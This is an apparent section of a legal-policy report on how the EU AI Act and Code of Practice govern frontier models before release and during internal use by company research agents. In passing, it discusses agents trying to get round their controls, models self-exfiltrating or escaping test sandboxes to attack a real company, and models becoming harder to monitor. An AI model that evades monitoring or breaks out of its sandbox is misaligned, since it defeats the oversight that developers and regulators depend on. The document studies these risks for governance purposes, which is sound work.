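Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent tools and "scaffolding", the software that turns a model into an agent. Since "use" includes use by the signatory, the company should test the model with the permissions its own agents will have, even if customers will get far fewer. It must consider the integrations it plans for the model and may also have to consider those it already uses for similar models. If the previous model runs experiments inside the company, the company can hardly rule out that the new one will do the same.

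However, this standard applies only to the full assessment. The example company starts the evaluations for it on 30 August, after its staff have used the model widely for four weeks. The lighter test at the end of July can omit the agent's tools.

Even a realistic test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose the company runs 500 agents, each of which completes 20 tasks a day for the 60 days between 2 August and release, and that an agent seriously tries to get round its controls once in every 100,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, then

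expected attempts in use = 500 × 20 × 60 / 100,000 = 6

chance of seeing at least one attempt in 5,000 test runs ≈ 1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 5%

The company would very probably see no attempts in testing, and then about six would occur during internal use. It would have to monitor the agents as they work to find those attempts.

The code's main monitoring duty is in Measure 3.5, which requires "post-market monitoring". The glossary limits this to the period from release until the company withdraws the model, so it does not cover the agents' work in August and September.

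Commitment 9 partly fills the gap. Signatories must keep track of serious incidents throughout the lifecycle, and Measure 9.1 requires them to consider using the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5 to do so. These include logging inputs and outputs, and monitoring written reasoning that outsiders cannot see. Signatories recognise in recital (j) that they cannot wait until after an incident to gather the relevant information, because by then it may be lost or overwritten. A company that kept no record of its agents' work before release would probably breach this commitment. But a duty to "consider" methods gives companies much more discretion than a duty to monitor. If the company's case for accepting the risk depends on monitoring, Measure 4.2 would also require it to have the monitoring in place before the agents start work.

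### Which signatories assess risk before internal use

There is little public evidence on this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) includes a survey with answer options ranging from no formal risk management for internal deployments to the same effort as for external ones. OpenAI's governance framework, which covers internal deployment "in some cases", seems to fall between the two. Pistillo notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set thresholds for automated AI research in their voluntary policies. A threshold shows which capabilities concern a company, but not whether the company tests for them before its own staff start using the model.

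The survey also includes questions about specific safeguards for broad internal use, including logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. The code sets no such period for routine logs. Thirty days would be too short for the example company, because by release it would have deleted the logs from August, when its agents first worked on the cluster.

American state law is more explicit than the code about internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". According to Kwon and Casper, the developers must also send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can argue about when the duty begins. But the largest American signatories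 presumably have to meet these requirements anyway, which weakens any objection that an assessment before internal use would be impractical.

### After release

Once the example company releases its model on 1 October, it must monitor its own agents as well as its customers' use. Under Measure 3.5, signatories that "provide and/or deploy" AI systems containing their own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. "Deploy" seems to cover not only products but also a coding agent that only the company's staff use, because the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and the Act's definitions prevail in the code.

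The code requires "appropriate" monitoring but does not set a minimum share of agent activity that a company must log or review. Outside evaluators' right of access under Measure 3.5 depends on which version of the model is on the market, so if the company's internal agents run on a stronger version that it has not released, the measure gives evaluators no right to test it.

A change in internal use can also require an update to the Model Report. Measure 7.6 lists changes that may undermine the case for accepting a model's risks, including more inference compute and a material change in the model's use or its integration into AI systems. If agents previously only fixed bugs, letting them design experiments for a successor model could easily qualify.

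If a change stays inside the company, the company does not have to update its report first. The agents could therefore start their new work before the update, although Measure 4.2 still requires the risks to be acceptable when they start.

Kwon and Casper's main criticism is that the company decides which changes are material. Internal models can change continuously as the company fine-tunes them on its own code, gives them new tools and connects them to other agents, and it could dismiss each step as too small to matter. Suppose the company treats a rise of five percentage points on a test of evading oversight as material, and each month's fine-tuning adds two points. If it compares each version only with the previous month's, it will never have to update the report.

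The measure concerns whether something has undermined the justification in the Model Report, so the company should instead compare the current version with the one the report describes. By that comparison, the total increase would pass five points in the third month. The criticism is right about verification, since the AI Office would depend on the company to notice and report the change.

A company can skip the six-monthly update when only the model's use has changed, which limits the protection the update gives. A company that gives the same agent a more sensitive job with the same tools may not have to make a routine update, though it would still have to update the report if the change undermined its case for accepting the risks.

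Using a less expensive model for the agents may not avoid these duties either. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. A released model trained with less than 10^25 operations could therefore come under the code because of what it can do as an agent.

### Two routes for a model that is never released

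A separately trained model that only researchers study probably falls outside the code. Once staff use it as an agent, there are two ways to argue that the company has placed it on the market.

The first relies on recital 97, which covers a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An agent needs software, tools and permissions around its model, so a company that uses one has normally built the model into a system. Pistillo concludes that most useful internal work would bring the model within the Act, and Kwon and Casper agree.

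The second route is to read "placing on the market" itself broadly. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo finds support for this reading in the EU's general guide to product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's deforestation regulation expressly includes use in the company's own business. On this reading, a company that supplies a model to its own staff for their work in the EU has placed it on the market, even without a separate AI system.

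The European Commission supports part of this argument in section 3.1 of its guidelines. Its examples of placing on the market include internal use of a model, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission repeats this test in its published answers on the guidelines.

A company could object that Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who put *systems* into service, but for *models* it mentions only placing on the market. If using a model internally were enough for the Act to apply, this distinction would have little effect. Pistillo acknowledges that this is a problem for the second route and finds the first more persuasive. The first route also has this problem, because it depends on a recital.

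He replies that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act would then apply to internal systems based on narrow, less capable models but not to those based on the most powerful general-purpose models. He concedes that this may fit the legislation, since the rules for general-purpose models are in some ways a lighter version of those for systems. His reply is a stronger argument about what the law should achieve than about what Article 2 means.

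### Is automated AI research "essential"?

Recital 97 limits the first route. Under it, the duties for models "in any case" should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, although much of his argument depends on its scope.

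The recital exempts internal processes that are not essential and do not affect people's rights. The Commission infers from this in its guidelines that using a model in other internal processes counts as placing it on the market. The inference does not strictly follow, but it is reasonable, because exempting some internal processes would have had little point if the Act never applied to any.

The table applies the two tests to a model that a company uses but never sells. The answers are inferences from the wording, because the guidelines require case-by-case assessment.

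| Internal use | Essential to a product or service for others? | Affects people's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which posts users of a social network see | Yes | Yes |
| Screening job applicants for an EU office | Probably not | Yes |
| Generating the training data for a model on sale | Probably | Not usually |
| Writing code and running experiments for the next commercial model | Disputed | Not usually |
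| Making a data centre somewhat more efficient | Probably not | No |
| Experiments that contribute to no product | No | No |

The first row is close to a real plan. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk as saying that Grok, xAI's model, would read every post on his social network to match users with content. Grok is already on the market, but a version that xAI trained separately and used only for this purpose would meet both tests.

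For automated AI research, the answer depends largely on what "providing" means. A company could argue that the word means supplying existing products. On that reading, the research would not be essential to the service, because the company's chatbot would still answer customers if its research agents stopped. On a broader reading, developing a product is part of providing it, and a company whose agents write nearly all its code could not produce the next model without them, or at least not on schedule.

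The narrower meaning seems more natural for exploratory research. It is less convincing when agents write the code that trains or runs a particular product, because the product then depends directly on their work. "Essential" should also mean more than useful. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's data centres may save a lot of money, but Google could presumably serve its customers without them. The argument that the agents are not essential will become weaker as companies give them more of the work and keep fewer people who could do it.

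The question may not matter for the models the code covers. The next sentence of recital 97, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", given their potential for serious harm. Because this sentence directly follows the exemption, the most natural reading is that the exemption does not cover these models. On that reading, the company would have placed its research model on the market by building it into an internal system and putting that system into service, whether or not the research was essential.

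The sentence is probably the best argument for covering automated research, but it is part of a recital and no court has ruled on it. A company could argue that "relevant obligations" means only those that already apply, but then the sentence would add nothing and the word "always" would serve little purpose. However, the Commission does not draw the broader conclusion in section 3.1, where it applies the same test for internal processes to all general-purpose models.

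### Work done in California

Even the broader reading requires a connection with the EU. Suppose a Californian company gives its research agent to 3,000 engineers in California and 40 in Dublin. Supplying the Dublin staff arguably puts the system into service for the company's own use in the Union, and recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. Pistillo gives staff in EU offices as an example, but says it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

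If the company denies the Dublin office access to the agent, the first route probably no longer applies. This would inconvenience 40 engineers, but that is minor compared with the work of a full assessment and a Model Report. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to keep their most powerful internal models outside Europe, even though a loss of control in California could affect Europeans just as badly.

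The Commission's test for internal processes might reach further. The first eight examples in its list of ways to place a model on the market all mention the Union market, but the example about internal processes mentions the Union only in connection with people's rights. Work in California might therefore count if it is essential to a product that Europeans buy. But the Commission requires its examples to be read in line with Articles 3(9) and 3(10), which refer to supply on the Union market. This makes the broader reading doubtful when the model and everyone using it are in California.

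Pistillo suggests that the Act might also apply through Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use an AI system's output in the Union. For example, a company's staff in Dublin might use research produced by its agent in California. The agent could then fall within the Act as an AI system. But using its output in the Union does not by itself place the underlying model on the market, so the code's duties would not necessarily follow.

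### If internal use counts as release

The two routes also affect models that a company plans to sell. If internal use can place a model on the market, it can do so months before the public launch. In the example, the company starts using its agents in an EU office on 2 August, and no exemption applies.

| Duty | If release is on 1 October | If internal use on 2 August counts as release |
|---|---|---|
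| Full assessment complete | By 1 October | By 2 August |
| Model Report | By 1 October, or 22 October with an interim report | By 2 August, or 23 August with an interim report |
| Monitoring under Measure 3.5 | From 1 October | From 2 August |

The company could not meet the earlier date on its present schedule, because an evaluation of 20 business days would have to start on 5 July, before pre-training ends. If it waited until instruction training finished on 30 July, it could evaluate the model from 2 to 27 August, take a week to decide, and give its staff access on 6 September. This would delay internal use by five weeks, but not necessarily the public release.

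The code's wording does not fit this result well. Samwald and colleagues repeatedly list a model's development, its availability on the market and its use separately, and they include user access among the possible trigger points for lighter tests. If wider staff access normally counted as release, a lighter test at that point would make little sense, because the company would already have to complete a full assessment. The drafters therefore probably did not expect ordinary internal use to count as release. But their expectations do not determine what the Act means by "placing on the market", and a company that gives its EU staff a powerful new agent before completing the full assessment takes a legal risk.

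## Checking and enforcing duties before release

Ignoring the code carries less legal risk than ignoring the Act, because the code is voluntary and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for infringing the Act but not for breaching the code alone. But the Commission judges a signatory's compliance with the Act mainly by whether it follows the code, so a broken commitment in the code is often the first evidence that a signatory has broken the law.

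### Breaking the code and breaking the Act

The table applies this distinction to the company in the running example. The last column is an inference from the wording of the Act. In every row except the first, the inference also depends on the assumption that Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before release, does not protect the company.

| What the company does | Breach of the code? | Breach of the Act? |
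|---|---|---|
| Fails to notify the Commission by 15 March | No, the deadline comes from the Act | Yes, of Article 52(1) |
| Confirms its Framework a month late | Yes | Not by itself, since Article 55 does not mention a Framework |
| Skips its quick tests in May and June | Yes | Possibly, if it had no other way to assess the risks |
| Keeps training although it foresees an unacceptable risk | Yes | Probably, if its safeguards were inadequate |
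| Leaves an unencrypted copy of the parameters on an employee's laptop | Yes | Probably, of the duty to provide adequate cybersecurity |
| Does not report a serious cyber-attack by its model | Yes | Yes, in the AI Office's view |

The last row also applies to companies that haven't signed the code. The European Commission states in its guidelines that the AI Office considers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyber-attacks and a model's self-exfiltration, to fall under the Act's own duty to report serious incidents. A non-signatory could dispute this in court.

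Following the code can also reduce a fine, because the Commission may treat the commitments a company has implemented, but not its signature alone, as a mitigating factor. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and access. These may come "throughout the entire model lifecycle", so the Commission evidently believes it can ask for access during training.

### The year without fines

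From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, providers had to comply but the Commission could not take enforcement action. It accepted that some companies would need time to implement every measure and invited those expecting difficulties to contact the AI Office. The guidelines say that from August 2026 the Commission will fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date".

That wording suggests that the Commission will pursue failures that continued into August 2026 rather than ones that had already ended. A fine for earlier conduct would be hard to defend, because Article 101 did not yet apply. The Hugging Face intrusion and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before the powers took effect, so the Commission would do better to show that a company's risk assessment or security was still inadequate in August. An overdue incident report would also be a good case to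 pursue, because the failure continues until the company files the report.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission will not require them to retrain these models where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

### What each power can reach

On its help page for the Act, the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fall short. The guidelines also encourage informal cooperation during training. A dialogue lets officials ask about an unfinished model without first settling whether Article 2(8) applies, but the company can decline to answer.

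For an internal version of a released model, the formal powers apply in full under the Commission's one-model rule. The other cases are less certain:

| Power | New model planned for release | Separate model, never released |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Yes, on the Commission's view of the lifecycle | At least enough to find out whether the Act covers it |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Yes, on the same view | Only if the Act covers it |
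| Require mitigation (Article 93) | Yes, after an evaluation | Only if the Act covers it |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall it (Article 93) | Can delay its release, but there is nothing to recall | No practical effect |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | Disputed until release | Only if the Act covers it, except for false answers about it |

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A company with at least one model on the EU market is clearly a provider, so the AI Office can ask how it trained a research model and what it uses the model for. The AI Office needs the answers to find out whether the Act covers the model. A company that has never released a model has a better argument for refusing, but it would have to explain why Article 52(1) still requires it to notify the Commission.

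**Evaluation.** Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 permits an evaluation to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. An alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt an investigation of systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore test the example company's model in June, but without the company's test results it might not know that the model deserved attention.

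**Corrective measures.** Article 93 gives the Commission only limited power to require corrective measures before release. Its general power to require compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not to Article 55. The Commission can require measures against systemic risk once its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". These could presumably include a pause in training or a limit on what internal agents may do, although the article mentions neither. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems.

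Withdrawal and recall are the most severe measures, but they work only if a model is on sale. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Pandit notes that these measures are limited even for released models, because a provider can say it has shut one down and moved to another.

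**Fines.** The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure, or giving incomplete or misleading information. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million.

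For a large company, the maximum is about eleven days' turnover (0.03 × 365). In the earlier example, pausing training would have delayed release by 25 days. Suppose each day of delay costs the company a share *c* of its average daily turnover, and that the chance of a maximum fine for not pausing is *p*. On money alone, the company saves by not pausing if

25 × c > 11 × p

If a maximum fine were certain, breaking the rule would save a company money only if the delay cost more than 44% of daily turnover. With a 10% chance of that fine, the threshold falls to 4.4%. The fine could therefore deter a company that expects the AI Office to find out, but is much less likely to deter one that expects its training records to stay private. A company would also consider its reputation and the possibility of losing access to the EU market.

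### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests on Monday, 24 August 2026. The best source for this date is Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which is consistent with this date. Later dates refer to other events. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's public confirmation to a press briefing on 1 September, and the requests about the hacking incidents followed in the autumn.

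In August, the Commission sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models and required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already had close discussions with some of them. If a company received no questions, that would therefore not mean that the AI Office was satisfied or uninterested.

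The questions on safety and security covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by humans or AI;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what companies do with their recommendations;
- how companies monitor the use of their models after release.

The first subject matters before release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen added in October that it included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The second can also concern testing before release, while the third concerns released models. None of these subjects expressly covers quick tests during training or the work of internal agents. The copyright strand dealt with training data, not with the risks of training. The requests are not public, and Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article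 55, so some requests may have covered more.

Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely but not for declining to answer, though the Commission can then demand an answer in a binding decision. The Commission seems to be following a similar procedure here. Euractiv reports that if the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

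### From questions to investigations

On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models. In November the Commission asked for more information, including where in the EU the incidents had had effects. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The monitoring question matters for internal use because companies often rely on monitoring to justify giving their agents wide permissions.

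According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The article cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. If the Commission adopts that theory, it will be the first formal test of a duty before release.

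By 4 December, the Commission had held its powers for 124 days, long enough for the example company to train its model from start to finish. Later cases may be quicker than an unusual first one, but at this pace an investigation that begins during a training run will normally end after the run has finished.

### Tests that escape

The Commission's position on testing is not entirely consistent. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. But according to Bot Mutiny, an anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both statements can be true if the duties apply during testing but the Commission chooses not to punish breaches until they affect the market. A signatory that skipped its tests would then face no action at the time, though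 the AI Office could hold it to account after release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disputes even this limited approach. He says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and considers it a stretch to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. That comparison gives the EU a reason to want to intervene but does not show that Article 2(8) permits it.

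The Commission has a better argument under the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. It could argue that an agent attacking a real company is being tested in those conditions, because it is no longer in a simulation. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which suggests a deliberate trial, not an accident. The argument is stronger when the developer knowingly connects the agent to the internet than when the agent finds an unknown flaw in its sandbox. In the OpenAI case, the Commission may not need this argument, because one of the two models was already on sale in Europe.

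Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asks whether it is enough for a company to say it did not want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. For fines, Article 101 already requires regulators to examine the company's precautions, because negligence depends on them. A company that had logged its agents' work and tested its sandbox would have a much better defence than one that had merely expected the sandbox to hold.

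### Staff and whistleblowers

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That is fewer than two per signatory of the code, and the unit must also deal with developers that haven't signed. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and can bring in outside experts, but 36 people cannot follow every large training run closely.

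In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and two other organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about compute and evaluation results. Compute is probably easier to check, because a training run leaves records of chips, running time and electricity. To check an evaluation result, officials would need the same version of the model, similar tools and enough skill to bring out its capabilities.

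Employees can provide information that officials would not otherwise know to request. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that two of the AI Office's three reporting routes require people to give their names. The exception is presumably the whistleblower tool. Another route is for companies that build products on someone else's model. These customers seldom see what happens before release, whereas an engineer at the company developing the model may know that it skipped a test or ignored an alarm.

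The code supports whistleblowers indirectly. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and its examples include telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who report systemic risks to the authorities. EU law also protects people who report breaches of the Act, although it is doubtful how much this helps employees in California, where much of the relevant work is done.

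### Systems built on the company's own model

The 2026 omnibus, which amended the AI Act, also affects who supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. Under the original Article 75(1), the AI Office could monitor these systems. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have made the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of most of them. The final law seems to have kept at least part of this change, because PPC Land describes one of the new complaint routes as covering AI systems under the AI Office's "exclusive competence".

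An internal coding agent is a system built on the company's own model, so this change could put the agent and the model under one supervisor. That would help officials find out what permissions the agent has. But it gives them few additional rules to enforce, because the Act's strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not writing training code. The omnibus also postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

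### Who could settle the question of internal use

The Commission could clarify its position fastest by revising its guidelines, for instance to state whether automated AI research counts as an internal process "essential" to a product. It has promised to revise them when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, but the guidelines set no date. At a meeting on 16 November, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on the automation of AI research, and the forum discussed AI agents as a possible topic for its future advice.

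The first review of the code is due by about mid-2027. The drafters could then restore the assessment before internal deployment that they removed from the second draft, which would bind signatories that accept the new version. The Commission can also approve a code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity in the EU. But the code is a stopgap until harmonised standards replace it, and neither a code nor guidelines can extend the Act to a model that Article 2(8) excludes.

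Only the EU courts can give a binding interpretation of that article. A company fined for its conduct before release would probably challenge the fine, and the case could take years. A dispute might never reach court, because under Article 93 a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
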